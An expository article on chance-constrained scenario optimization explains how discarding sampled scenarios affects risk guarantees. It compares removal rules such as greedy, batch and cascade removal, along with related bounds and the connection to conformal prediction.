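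A rule that needs less computation uses the Lagrange multipliers that most solvers report with the solution. The multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the objective would fall if the user loosened it slightly. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) describes a rule that deletes the scenario with the largest multiplier and solves again. According to *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014), Calafiore had proposed both this idea and the greedy rule. A multiplier gives the slope at the current solution but not how far the solution can move before another constraint stops it. In the interval example, both end points have the same multiplier, so the rule provides no basis for choosing which end to shorten.

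Batch removal deletes all the active constraints at once, solves the problem again and repeats this with the new active constraints. It needs the fewest solves, but it deletes some scenarios whose removal hardly helps. In the interval example it deletes both 0 and 1, which leaves an interval of length 0.88. One batch scheme, the cascade of Romao and colleagues, compensates for this with a tighter guarantee.

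The computing costs differ enormously. Romao and colleagues compare greedy and batch removal for 2,000 scenarios, ten variables and 100 discards, and the other rows follow from the same numbers:

| Removal rule | Problems to solve | For N = 2,000, k = 100, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible set | C(N,k) | about 10^171 |
| Greedy, trying all remaining scenarios | Nk − k(k−1)/2 | 195,050 |
| Greedy, trying support constraints only | k(d+1) + 1 | 1,101 |
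| Largest multiplier | k + 1 | 101 |
| Batches of d active constraints | k/d + 1 | 11 |

These differences matter most when the computer has to solve the problem repeatedly. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans from the new state, sampling and discarding scenarios each time. Discarding more scenarios improves the plan but requires a larger sample to keep the same guarantee. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* therefore recommends discarding as many as computing power allows.

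### What optimal removal guarantees about the cost

The discarding theorem limits the risk of a solution but does not tell the user how good its cost is. For optimal removal, Campi and Garatti prove a second result, their Theorem 6.1. Let J*(ε) be the lowest cost of any decision with V ≤ ε, which a planner could reach only with full knowledge of P. Choose a margin ν between 0 and ε. If

C(k+d−1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) + Σ_{i=k+1}^{N} C(N,i) (ε − ν)^i (1 − ε + ν)^(N−i) ≤ β,

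then with probability at least 1 − β the solution has V ≤ ε and costs no more than J*(ε − ν). The sampled design thus costs no more than the best possible design for a slightly stricter risk level.

The first term is the discarding bound. The second comes from considering the ideal decision at risk level ε − ν, which fails on a set of situations with probability at most ε − ν. If at most k of the N scenarios fall in that set, the optimizer could discard them, and the ideal decision would satisfy all the others. An optimal rule does at least as well as the ideal decision in that case. The cost guarantee can therefore fail only if more than k scenarios fall in the set, and the second term bounds the probability of this. The argument does not cover a greedy rule, which may not find the best scenarios to discard.

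k must be below εN by some margin to keep the risk below ε, and it must exceed (ε − ν)N by some margin for the cost guarantee to hold. Both margins grow roughly like the square root of N, but the gap between εN and (ε − ν)N is νN, which grows in proportion to N, so a large enough sample always leaves room for a suitable k. Halving ν requires about four times as many scenarios.

In the running example with N = 552, k = 93, ε = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.135, so the stock lies between 0.80 and 0.85 with probability 0.865. Dropping the largest demands is optimal here and requires no search. Campi and Garatti concede that optimal removal can be impractical in general, and they present the theorem mainly for its theoretical interest.

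Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, use a similar argument to estimate how much a heuristic has missed. If a user draws a fresh sample of N scenarios and optimally discards the full share ε, the ideal decision for ε violates at most εN of them with probability of about one half. In that case, the sampled optimum is at most J*(ε). The lowest of ten such optima, from ten independent samples, is therefore a lower bound on J*(ε) with a confidence of about 99.9%. If the greedy solution's objective value is only slightly above this bound, a better search is hardly worth the effort. When a solver stops early, its lower bound can replace the exact optimum, but the result is weaker. Without discards the method becomes impractical, because the sampled optimum is then rarely below J*(ε). For ε = 0.01 and 500 scenarios per sample,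 reaching the same confidence would take 1,048 samples.

### Finite decision sets

Luedtke and Ahmed also give a risk guarantee that does not need convexity. They assume that the set of possible decisions is finite, as when a planner chooses which of n depots to open. Let α be the share of the sample that a decision may violate, with α < ε, and let B be the number of decisions with V > ε. The probability that at least one of these bad decisions violates no more than αN scenarios is at most

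B · exp(−2N(ε − α)²).

Each bad decision is fixed before sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it passes the sampled test. Summing these probabilities over all B bad decisions gives the result. The guarantee covers every decision that passes the test, so a greedy rule or a local search may pick any of them, as in Campi and Garatti's theorem. The union bound here is over decisions, whereas theirs is over sets of discarded scenarios and uses convexity to limit the decisions each set can lead to.

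The required number of scenarios grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible decisions, but it rises steeply as the discarded share approaches the permitted risk. With 100 yes-or-no choices, ε = 0.1 and β = 10^−5, a user needs 809 scenarios if none are discarded, 16,166 if 5% are discarded, and about 404,000 if 9% are. Luedtke and Ahmed regard such sample sizes as very conservative, and suggest solving a smaller problem and then testing its solution on a large new sample.

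They also show that with α = ε, the probability that the sampled problem returns an exactly optimal decision approaches one exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The rate depends on how close the decisions' violation probabilities are to ε. With many decisions, some may be very close, and the result then gives no useful sample size.

### How discarding moves the actual risk towards the limit

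The two versions of the running example have nearly the same probability of a false certificate, about 0.035 for ε = 0.2, but the violation probability behaves very differently below the limit:

| | N = 15, k = 0 | N = 552, k = 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Average V | 0.0625 | 0.170 |
| Standard deviation of V | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| Probability that V is below 0.1 | 0.79 | less than one in a million |
| Probability that V is between 0.15 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
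| Average V when the certificate is false | 0.25 | 0.206 |

With fifteen scenarios, the planner usually runs far less risk than permitted but occasionally goes well over the limit of 0.2. With 552 scenarios and 93 discards, the risk is nearly always just below the limit, and any excess is very small. Both changes require the larger sample, but if the planner collected 552 demands and discarded none, the average violation probability would fall to 0.002 and the stock would be close to 1.

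The permitted share k/N approaches ε as N grows because random fluctuations shrink. If a fixed set of situations has probability ε, the share of the sample that falls in it differs from ε by an amount of order 1/√N. At the same β, the planner may discard none of 15 demands, 93 of 552 (17%), or 1,927 of 10,000 (19%).

Campi and Garatti point out that discarding scenarios also reduces the differences in violation probability between problems. Without discards, a problem with ten variables but a single support constraint has one tenth of the average violation probability of a fully supported one. With 500 discards, both solutions violate 500 sampled scenarios by construction, so whether a problem has one support constraint or ten makes little difference.

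The number of violated scenarios must stay below εN by some margin. Dumouchelle and colleagues let the exact solver violate the full share ε of its 1,000 scenarios and then tested each solution on a million new ones. On the largest knapsack problems, only 25% of the solutions met a 10% risk limit, 5% met a 5% limit and none met a 1% limit. In tests with non-Gaussian uncertainty, 65% of the solutions exceeded a 1% limit even with 10,000 scenarios. A single decision with a risk slightly above ε violates no more than εN of the sampled scenarios about half of the time, and the solver searches through a vast number of decisions for the best one that meets this condition.

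Their own method also uses nearly all of the permitted risk, but leaves a margin. It produces 1,000 candidate solutions, checks them on a million scenarios not used to produce them, and takes the best one whose failure rate is at least 0.22 percentage points below the limit. Every solution in their main tests met the limit, and the average cost stayed within 0.64% of the best known in every setting. The method depends on a computer that can generate new scenarios quickly, so it does not help a user who has only a fixed set of records.

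### Unused risk as waste or as a safety margin

In engineering, leaving permitted risk unused is often wasteful. Picallo and Dörfler simulated a power grid with 123 nodes, where solar and wind plants should feed in as much energy as possible while the voltages stay within their limits with 95% probability. Discarding scenarios let the plants feed in around 1–2% more energy than the standard scenario approach did. The highest voltage in the grid rose on average from 1.040 to 1.041, still well below the limit of 1.050. An operator who knew the true voltages could have fed in 10–15% more, so discarding recovered only a small part of the energy lost to uncertainty. Picallo and Dörfler still expect that the gain could be worth millions across all distribution grids.

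The same shift may be unwelcome to someone who set ε as a ceiling and expected most designs to stay well below it. If many planners each collect their own sample, moving from the first version of the running example to the second raises their average rate of shortages from 6% to 17%, although their certificates still have the same ε and nearly the same β. Luedtke and Ahmed distinguish "hard" constraints, with an ε of perhaps one in a million, from "soft" ones, where ε is 1% or 5% and the user accepts some violations if doing so saves enough money. Discarding scenarios suits soft constraints, because it uses the permitted risk wherever this lowers the cost.

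A user who wants low typical risk has to ask for it through a smaller ε or fewer discards. A planner with 552 demands could choose to drop only 33 of them. The average violation probability would then be about 6%, as with fifteen demands and no discards, but the certified limit at the same β would be about 8% instead of 20%.

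## What the freedom to choose costs

The discarding theorem multiplies its binomial sum by the combinatorial factor C(k+d−1, k). For the strip around 2,000 points with 90 discards, this factor is 3,049,501. It comes from double counting in the proof, and it is also the number of solutions the optimizer can choose from after seeing the data.

### How many solutions there are to choose from

Let T(ε) be the binomial sum without the factor:

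T(ε) = Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

For fully supported problems, Campi and Garatti calculate how many level-k solutions (those that violate exactly the k discarded scenarios) have a violation probability above ε, on average over samples:

E[number of level-k solutions with V > ε] = C(k+d−1, k) · T(ε).

For ε = 0 the sum T equals one, so the average number of level-k solutions is exactly the combinatorial factor. A fully supported problem in fact has this number of level-k solutions in every sample, apart from cases of probability zero, by a result from geometry that Campi and Garatti take from a 1995 paper by Jiří Matoušek.

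A stock problem shows where the number comes from. Suppose a firm supplies d warehouses and wants to keep total stock low, and each scenario is a demand at one warehouse. If the firm may leave k demands unmet, it only has to decide how many to leave unmet at each warehouse, because it will always leave the largest ones there unmet. If each warehouse has more than k demands in the sample, the level-k solutions therefore correspond to the ways of splitting k unmet demands among d warehouses. With two unmet demands and three warehouses, there are C(4, 2) = 6 ways.

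The count is the same when the constraints are less neatly arranged. *On Spheres with k Points Inside* (Edelsbrunner, Garber and Saghafian, 2024) proves this for a geometric problem that corresponds, in the plane, to a scenario program with three variables. Given a set of points, the paper considers all triangles between them whose circumscribed circle has exactly k points inside, and counts how many of these triangles cover a given location. As the location moves, the count can change only when the location crosses an edge of a triangle, but every edge has equally many such triangles on both sides. The count is therefore the same everywhere, and one convenient arrangement is enough to calculate it. The paper places the points along three rays that start at the location. Each triangle then has one corner on each ray, and its circle encloses the points closer to the location, so the triangles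 correspond to the ways of splitting k among three rays.

T(ε) is the average number of bad solutions divided by the total number, which is the probability that a level-k solution picked at random has a violation probability above ε. The factor in front of T(ε) allows for someone who looks at all the level-k solutions and picks a bad one whenever one exists.

### One variable leaves no choice

With d = 1, the factor is one because there is only one level-k solution. In the running example, a careful planner and a reckless one therefore end up with the same stock. Calafiore (2026) shows in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* that, in this case, for any continuous distribution, the violation probability follows a beta distribution with mean (k+1)/(N+1), and the probability of a false certificate is exactly T(ε).

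The same is true of a problem with many variables if its solution never has more than one support constraint. The single-period power schedule that Geng and Xie studied has this property, and discarding scenarios there weakens the guarantee only through the extra terms in the sum.

### The shortest interval is the least safe

With a second variable, the optimizer can choose which scenarios to violate. One example is finding the shortest interval that contains all but k of N points on a line. The optimizer can drop j points on the left and k − j on the right, for any j from 0 to k, so there are k + 1 level-k solutions. If the points are uniform on [0,1], an interval's violation probability is one minus its length, so by minimizing length the optimizer picks the candidate with the highest violation probability.

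The smallest case can be worked out exactly. Let N = 15, k = 1 and ε = 0.2. The fifteen points divide [0,1] into sixteen gaps, all with the same distribution. Dropping the lowest point leaves out three gaps, namely the two outermost ones and the second from the left. Dropping the highest point leaves out the two outermost ones and the second from the right. The shorter interval is the one that leaves out the larger of the two inner gaps:

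| Interval that the user keeps | Probability that V > 0.2 | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| The longer of the two | 0.264 | 0.156 |
| One picked at random | 0.398 | 0.188 |
| The shorter of the two | 0.532 | 0.219 |
| Limit from the discarding theorem | 0.796 | – |

A user who always drops the highest point also gets 0.398, because that rule does not compare the two intervals. Romao and colleagues find the same for balanced trimming, which drops the same number of points from each end and has a false-certificate probability of exactly T(ε).

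The theorem's limit of 0.796 is the sum of the probabilities that each of the two intervals is bad. This sum counts a sample twice if both intervals are bad, which happens with probability 0.264, and subtracting this gives 0.532. Double counting therefore accounts for only part of the factor of two. The overlap shrinks as the certificate becomes stricter. With 100 points instead of 15, an interval picked at random has V > 0.2 with probability 6.8 × 10^−8, the shorter one with probability 12.6 × 10^−8, and the theorem's limit is 13.7 × 10^−8. Nearly the whole factor of two is then a real increase in risk from choosing. With many discards, neighbouring intervals differ by only one point at each end and tend to be bad together, so the factor probably overstates the increase more.

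How much the choice weakens the guarantee also depends on the distribution. An exponential distribution thins out to the right, so the highest of the fifteen points usually lies far from the rest, and the shortest interval drops it with probability 14/15. The optimizer then behaves almost like a user who always drops the highest point, and its probability of a false certificate differs from 0.398 by at most 1/15. A user who does not know P cannot tell whether it is uniform or exponential, so a distribution-free theorem has to allow for the uniform case.

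### Why the choice adds risk

When the user picks one of the two intervals at random, the average violation probability is 3/16, or (k+d)/(N+1). *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this value as an upper limit for a rule that removes support constraints in batches. Calafiore extends this limit to any stable rule, meaning one whose decision stays the same when a scenario that was neither discarded nor needed to determine the decision is deleted from the sample.

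The shortest interval exceeds this limit, with an average of 3.5/16, because the rule is not stable. Suppose the three lowest points are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.18 and the two highest are 0.90 and 0.97. The shortest interval that leaves out one point runs from 0.05 to 0.90. The point 0.10 lies inside this interval, but without it in the sample, dropping 0.05 would shorten the interval more than dropping 0.97, and the shortest interval would run from 0.18 to 0.97. Because 0.10 affected which interval was chosen, it is no longer an unbiased test of that interval.

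The theorem's condition on removal rules allows this kind of influence. In his paper on exact risk laws, Calafiore attributes the factor to the wide class of removal rules that the condition allows.

### The worst possible removal rule

To find out how much of the factor any proof could remove, Campi and Garatti consider the worst rule the theorem allows, which always picks the level-k solution with the largest violation probability. This rule produces a false certificate whenever the sample has at least one level-k solution with V > ε.

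Let S be the set of samples where this happens. A sample outside S has no bad level-k solutions, and a sample in S has at least one and at most C(k+d−1, k) of them. The average number of bad solutions therefore lies between P(S) and C(k+d−1, k) · P(S). Since this average equals C(k+d−1, k) · T(ε), it follows that

T(ε) ≤ P(S) ≤ C(k+d−1, k) · T(ε).

P(S) would equal the lower limit if every sample's level-k solutions were either all bad or all good. It would equal the upper limit if no sample had more than one bad solution. The interval example with fifteen points lies in between, because samples with at least one bad interval have 1.5 on average. Campi and Garatti wrote in 2011 that nobody knew the exact value of P(S) in general.

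Romao and colleagues object that the lower limit only shows that a suitable problem and removal rule exist, without identifying them. An ordinary algorithm could not follow the most harmful rule, because comparing violation probabilities requires knowledge of P. With uniform points on a line, however, the algorithm can follow that rule without knowing P, simply by minimizing the length of the interval, which is what the user asked for.

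The lower limit also applies to future theorems: if a guarantee covers every convex problem and every removal rule, its bound on the probability of a false certificate cannot be smaller than T(ε). A user who wants a smaller bound has to know something about the problem, and may have to restrict the removal rule even to be sure of achieving T(ε).

### Picking a solution at random

One way to restrict the rule is to choose at random. In *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, Cannon (2017) proves that a level-k solution picked at random has V > ε with probability at most T(ε), and exactly T(ε) if the problem is fully supported. If the number of support constraints varies between problems or samples, its maximum replaces d in the bound. Its minimum gives a lower bound on the probability that V > ε, which shows how small the violation probability is likely to be.

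Listing all the level-k solutions and drawing one is impractical, since the strip with 90 discards could have three million of them. Cannon's algorithm instead solves the problem for only r randomly chosen scenarios, then counts how many of all N scenarios the solution violates. If the count is k, the solution is a randomly selected level-k solution.

This works because the ignored scenarios act as a test set, as in the proof of the discarding theorem. In the fully supported case, the violation probability v of a solution based on r scenarios has a density proportional to

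v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(r−d).

If the solution violates k of the other N − r scenarios and satisfies the rest, this outcome multiplies the density by v^k (1 − v)^(N−r−k), which makes it proportional to

v^(k+d−1) (1 − v)^(N−k−d).

Under this density, the probability that v exceeds ε is exactly T(ε). The number r cancels out, although it still determines which counts are likely.

For the strip with N = 2,000 and d = 5, a subset of about 104 points gives an average of 90 violations, but counts of 50 or 130 would not be unusual. Cannon therefore repeats the procedure with fresh samples, and calculates in advance how many repetitions are needed to get a count within a given range with a chosen probability. This suits problems where a computer can generate scenarios with little computation. The user may select a repetition by its count, because the bound holds separately for each count. Selecting the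 repetition with the narrowest strip would again favour strips that new points tend to fall outside.

The randomly chosen solution usually has a worse objective value than the best one. In the example with fifteen points, the average length is 0.81 for a random interval and 0.78 for the shorter one. With uniform data, shortening the interval raises the violation probability by the same amount.

Cannon warns that the better bound does not extend to greedy removal. Removal by any criterion that may be correlated with the violation probability requires the discarding theorem's bound, and the objective is such a criterion. Greedy removal may miss the solution with the lowest objective value, but it still favors low values, and a decision often has a low objective value because it prepares for fewer situations.

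To show the size of the difference, Cannon compares the two bounds for 500 samples, of which the solution satisfies 375 and violates 125. The problem may have anywhere from one to ten support constraints. The combinatorial factor is then about 29 trillion. Solving Cannon's formulas at the 5% and 95% levels gives these ranges for the violation probability:

| How the solution was chosen | 5% level | 95% level | Width |
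|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| By any rule | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The solution violates a quarter of the sampled scenarios in both cases. If the user picked it at random, the true violation probability is probably close to a quarter. If an optimizer picked it, the theorem does not rule out 0.44 at the same confidence level. Cannon also varies the sample size while keeping three quarters of the samples satisfied. With 200 or more samples, the range for an arbitrary rule is more than twice as wide as for random selection, and the ratio increases with the sample size.

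### Why a factor of three million costs so little

For the strip with N = 2,000, k = 90 and β = 10^−10, the certified risk is 0.0977 (listed as 0.097 in Campi and Garatti's table). Without the factor, it would be about 0.0837, so the freedom to choose among three million strips adds 1.4 percentage points. Without the factor, the user could also discard 112 points instead of 90 at the same risk level, or obtain the same certificate with about 1,710 points instead of 2,000.

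The cost is small because the binomial tail shrinks exponentially as ε moves away from the share of violated scenarios. To satisfy the theorem with the factor, the user has to push T(ε) below β divided by the factor. This is the same as asking for a confidence parameter of 3.3 × 10^−17 instead of 10^−10. By the Chernoff bound, the margin that the user must leave between k + d − 1 and εN is about

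√(2εN · [ln(1/β) + ln C(k+d−1, k)]).

The factor's logarithm, 14.9, is added to ln(1/β), which is 23.0. The margin scales with the square root of this sum, so the factor makes it 28% wider at a given ε.

The logarithm of the factor grows roughly like (d − 1) ln k when k is much larger than d. The number of variables therefore matters more than the number of discards. For N = 2,000, k = 90 and β = 10^−10, the theorem's condition gives the following values:

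| Variables (d) | Factor | Certified ε | Certified ε without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 1.7 trillion | 0.112 | 0.087 |

The additional variables hardly change the result in the last column, because there they only lengthen the binomial sum. Almost all of the increase in the third column comes from having more solutions to choose from.

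As the data grows, the factor increases but adds less to the certified risk. With 20,000 points and 900 discards, the five-variable strip has a factor of 28 billion, which adds only 0.5 percentage points. The factor's logarithm rises from 14.9 to 24.0, while the random fluctuations that the margin has to cover become much smaller relative to N.

The factor raises the certified risk more, however, when the user accepts an ordinary confidence level. With N = 2,000, k = 90, d = 5 and β = 0.05, the certified risk is 0.078 with the factor and 0.056 without it, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The logarithm of 1/β is only 3.0 here, so the factor accounts for most of the total under the square root. It makes the gap between the certified risk and the 4.5% of points outside the strip about three times as wide. This is why the factor makes a large difference in Cannon's comparison, which uses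 5% and 95% levels, and a much smaller one in Campi and Garatti's table. A user who demands near-certainty already needs a wide margin for bad luck in the sample, so covering the optimizer's choice as well widens it by relatively little.

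## Removal rules that earn a tighter guarantee

A user who gives up some freedom in choosing which scenarios to violate can eliminate the combinatorial factor from the bound. Picking a level-k solution at random does this but ignores the objective. Other rules improve the objective at every step and have the same bound, because a small set of scenarios can reproduce both the removals and the final decision.

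### Compression sets

A compression set is a subset of the sample from which the algorithm computes the same decision as from the whole sample. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, traces the idea to an unpublished 1986 manuscript by Littlestone and Warmuth. Suppose the planner in the running example samples fifteen demands, drops the two largest and stocks the third largest. Applying the same rule to only the three largest demands gives the same stock, so those three demands are a compression set of size k + d.

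The shortest interval needs more points. In the earlier example, the optimizer dropped 0.97 and returned the interval from 0.05 to 0.90. Reproducing that result requires these three points and also 0.10, which determined which end to shorten. If the optimizer sees only the first three, it drops 0.05 and returns the interval from 0.90 to 0.97.

The guarantee follows from the argument behind the 2008 theorem. Suppose every sample has exactly one compression set of size s, and the decision computed from it satisfies all the other scenarios. The compression set can then take the place of the d support constraints in that argument, which leads to the same formula with s in place of d:

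P^N{V > ε} = Σ_{i=0}^{s−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

For s = k + d, the right-hand side is T(ε), the discarding bound without its factor. Romao and colleagues take this result from a 2015 paper by Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros. It counts the discarded scenarios, like the support constraints, as data that shaped the decision, whereas the proof of the discarding theorem used them as a test that the decision had to fail.

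### The cascade

Romao and colleagues built a removal rule around this result. Their cascade is a form of batch removal with d scenarios per batch: the algorithm removes the d support constraints of each solution until it has removed k scenarios, and one last solve gives the decision. Its violation probability satisfies

P^N{V > ε} ≤ T(ε).

The k removed scenarios and the d final support constraints form the compression set, because running the cascade on these k + d scenarios alone gives the same final solution. The set includes the d support constraints from the first stage, which determine the first solution, and that solution satisfies all the other scenarios in the set. The algorithm therefore finds the same first solution and removes the same d scenarios. The same argument applies at every later stage.

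The final decision may satisfy a fresh scenario that would have changed one of the earlier solutions, and with it the list of removals. The proof counts such a scenario as a failure, so the theorem bounds a somewhat larger risk than V. The two risks agree, and the bound becomes an equality, if two conditions hold. Every problem in the cascade must be fully supported, and any scenario that is a support constraint at some stage must be violated by every solution that d of the remaining scenarios could produce. The running example meets the second condition, and so does the interval when the rule trims both ends equally. Romao and colleagues offer no general way to check it, but the upper bound holds without it.

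The cascade also does not require the final solution to violate every discarded scenario. In one illustration with two variables and six scenarios, the algorithm removes four scenarios in two batches, and the final solution satisfies one of them. The discarding theorem would not cover this outcome, but the cascade bound does because its proof does not rely on the discarded scenarios being violated.

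In exchange, k must be a multiple of d. If a solution has fewer than d support constraints, the algorithm must fill the batch with other scenarios, taken in an order fixed beforehand. Removing these extra scenarios does not improve the current solution. In a problem with ten variables but only one support constraint at each stage, they make up nine of every ten discards. The guarantee holds for any such order, but the objective value may depend on the order the user picks.

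Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou took a first step towards other values of k in *Tight sampling and discarding bounds for scenario programs* (2021), under a hard-to-verify assumption that they removed in 2023. Calafiore notes that the resulting bound can be conservative when k is not a multiple of d.

For the strip around 2,000 points with 90 discards, the cascade would give the lower certified risk of 8.4%. But it would produce a different strip from the greedy rule, so the widths in Campi and Garatti's table do not apply to it.

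Romao and colleagues compared the effect of the old and new bounds on the objective in a production problem. A manufacturer makes the same good at ten sites, and the amount of each resource that a site needs per unit is random. The aim is to produce as much as possible while limiting the risk of running out of a resource. With N = 2,000, d = 10 and β = 10^−6, they computed how many scenarios each bound allows the user to discard at each ε, and compared the resulting objective values. At ε = 0.08, the discarding theorem allows 59 discards and the cascade bound allows 96. The algorithm removes scenarios in batches of ten, so it discards 90, and the objective value improves by about 4%. At ε = 0.03, the cascade bound allows 18 discards but the algorithm can remove only 10, and they found no improvement at this or lower risk levels.

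### Bounds that ask nothing of the discards

The cascade bound and the discarding theorem both exclude samples in which constraints coincide with positive probability, as when demand comes in whole barrels. Berger points out that a user who does not know P cannot check this condition. His own bound needs neither this condition nor violated discards. It assumes only that the algorithm solving the retained problem ignores the order of the scenarios, keeps its decision when someone adds a scenario that the decision already satisfies, and always has a compression set of at most d scenarios. Under these assumptions, the probability of a false certificate is at most

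C(N,k) · C(N−k,d) · min_m (1 − ε)^(N−k−m) / C(m,d),

where m ranges from d to N − k.

The derivation of the bound starts with a fixed set of k discarded scenarios and a fixed group of d retained ones, which is combined with m − d other retained scenarios. Every group of d among these m scenarios is equally likely to be their compression set, so the fixed group is the compression set with probability 1/C(m,d). If the decision produced by this group has V > ε, it satisfies all the remaining N − k − m scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k−m). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all groups and all sets of discards gives the bound. The bound holds for every m, so the user can choose the m that minimizes it.

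Adding up over all C(N,k) sets of discards is expensive, because nothing in the argument offsets their number. In the discarding theorem, the small probability that a decision violates all k discards did this. Berger compares the available bounds for N = 500, k = 50 and β = 0.05. For two numbers of variables, the formulas certify the following risks:

| Bound | Condition on the discards | ε for d = 10 | ε for d = 100 |
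|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Batches of d, including all support constraints | 0.14 | not available |
| Discarding theorem | The solution violates all of them | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Margellos and colleagues, 2015 | None | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Berger | None | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Berger's bound improves on the 2015 bound roughly when there are more variables than discards. The basic cascade cannot be used in those cases, because its first batch would exceed k. When the cascade can be used, its advantage is large.

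Berger also describes cascades as restrictive, suboptimal and computationally expensive. The last point depends on the alternative, since greedy removal needs many more solves.

### Which discards can count as part of the decision

In his September 2026 paper on exact risk laws, Calafiore gives two conditions that must hold for the exact formula to apply. Both concern the scenarios responsible for a decision, which he calls its boundary. The first condition is that, when the sample is split into two parts, the decision computed from the first part alone satisfies every scenario in the second if and only if the first part contains the whole boundary. The second is that deleting scenarios outside the boundary leaves the boundary unchanged. If the boundary also always has s members, V follows a beta distribution with parameters s and N − s + 1, whatever the distribution P. The proof does not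 use convexity.

The cascade fits this description. Its k + d scenarios are a boundary for the slightly stricter notion of success used in the proof, so the risk under that notion has exactly the beta distribution with parameters k + d and N − k − d + 1. The violation probability of the final decision never exceeds this risk.

The analysis also explains why the bound needs the factor even when the final solution violates every discarded scenario. A violated scenario does not necessarily help to reconstruct the decision, and deleting a scenario that the solution satisfies, such as the point 0.10 in the interval example, may change which scenarios the algorithm removes. The general theorem has to cover rules of this kind.

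It is not enough either that a few scenarios can describe the decision. Calafiore gives the example of points drawn uniformly on a circle, where the rule accepts the whole circle except the largest gap between neighbouring points. The two ends of that gap describe the decision completely. If they were a proper boundary, fifteen points would give an average violation probability of 2/16, or 0.125. The actual average is about 0.22, because the rule excludes the largest of the fifteen gaps. A new point inside that gap would split it, and the rule might then exclude a gap somewhere else.

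If a removal rule lacks a proper boundary, a user can sometimes find a smaller set of accepted situations that has one. For the shortest interval that leaves out one point, both candidates contain the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest point. This inner interval has a boundary of four scenarios, and the returned interval cannot be riskier because it contains the inner one. With fifteen points and ε = 0.2, the inner interval limits the probability of a false certificate to 0.648, compared with 0.796 from the discarding theorem and an exact value of 0.532. With 100 points, the theorem gives the tighter bound, 1.4 × 10^−7 against 5.8 × 10^−7 from the inner interval. The inner interval leaves out an extra point, which loosens its bound more as the certificate becomes stricter.

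Calafiore also mentions a general inequality for rules that have a stable compression set but no proper boundary, but it is very loose. When the discards belong to the compression set, the limit on V contains the term 64k/N, so it exceeds one and is uninformative once the user discards more than about 1.6% of the sample, as happens for the strip with 90 discards.

The size of the boundary may also vary from sample to sample. Suppose a firm stocks two goods with independent demands, and each scenario gives the demand for both. The boundary has one member if the same scenario has the highest demand for both goods, and two otherwise. With 20 scenarios, treating the observed size as fixed would give an average risk of 1/21, or 4.8%, in the first case and 9.5% in the second. The true average is 9.3% in both cases, because the stock levels don't depend on whether the two highest demands occurred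 in the same scenario. The correct distribution depends on how the probabilities of the different sizes change with N. Calafiore proves that without this information, the observed size alone cannot support any useful guarantee that holds for all rules and distributions.

### The link to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a machine-learning method, puts a margin of error around a model's predictions. In its common split version, the user takes N examples not used to fit the model, records the error of each prediction, and uses one of the largest errors as the margin. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this is a scenario program with one variable, which minimizes the margin while covering all but the k largest errors. The next error exceeds the margin with probability (k+1)/(N+1). For example, a user with 99 errors who discards the 9 largest and uses the tenth largest as the margin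 has exactly a 10% chance of missing the next value.

They also work in the other direction, using conformal prediction to derive the average violation probability of fully supported scenario programs, d/(N+1). Calafiore's March 2026 paper extends the derivation to discarded scenarios. The mathematics is the leave-one-out argument from the basic theory with one more case.

Draw N + 1 scenarios and apply the removal rule to all of them. It discards k, and at most d of the retained ones determine the decision. Now set one scenario aside and apply the rule to the other N. Suppose the scenario set aside was neither discarded nor needed to determine the decision. If the rule is stable, leaving this scenario out does not change the decision. The decision satisfied the scenario when the rule retained it, so it still does. A fresh scenario can therefore be violated only if it would itself have been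 discarded or would have helped to determine the decision. At most k + d of the N + 1 scenarios are of this kind. The data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the fresh one. Hence

E[V] ≤ (k+d)/(N+1).

The argument needs a stable rule. Calafiore warns that arbitrary removal heuristics do not automatically qualify. Choosing the shortest interval does not qualify. For general discards, O'Sullivan and colleagues multiply the limit by the combinatorial factor. For the strip, this gives a number far above one, so the discarding theorem is more useful, with a bound of 9.8% on the average. A stable rule would lower that bound to 95/2,001, or about 4.7%.

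This law limits the average risk over samples, but only weakly limits how often a sample leads to a much riskier decision. Applied to the 4.7%, Markov's inequality guarantees only that V exceeds 8.4% with probability at most 0.57. For the same strip problem, the cascade's tail bound limits this probability to 10^−10. The law for the average does assume less about the data, because it requires scenarios to be exchangeable but not independent. For instance, it would hold for records drawn without replacement from a finite archive, if the next case came from the same archive.

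*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) uses the cascade to choose several parameters in one optimization over all the data. The split method adjusts only one number, so the user has to fix the shape of the prediction set in advance, often by setting aside part of the data to fit it. For 999 examples, five parameters and a target miss rate of 10%, the cascade algorithm removes 19 batches of five. The 95 discarded examples and the five final support constraints make up 100 of the 1,000 places in the formula, or 10%. In experiments with ellipsoids and with sets made of several separate regions, the method met its coverage target. Its coverage varied less between samples than that of methods that split the data, and in most settings its sets were smaller or of similar size.

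### What a restricted rule gives up

At the same number of discards, a rule that may drop any k scenarios can always match or improve on the cascade's objective value. With fifteen uniform points and two discards, the cascade trims one point from each end and returns an interval with an average length of 0.75, while the shortest interval that leaves out two points averages 0.70. The cascade can achieve a better objective value only if its tighter bound permits more discards at the same certified risk.

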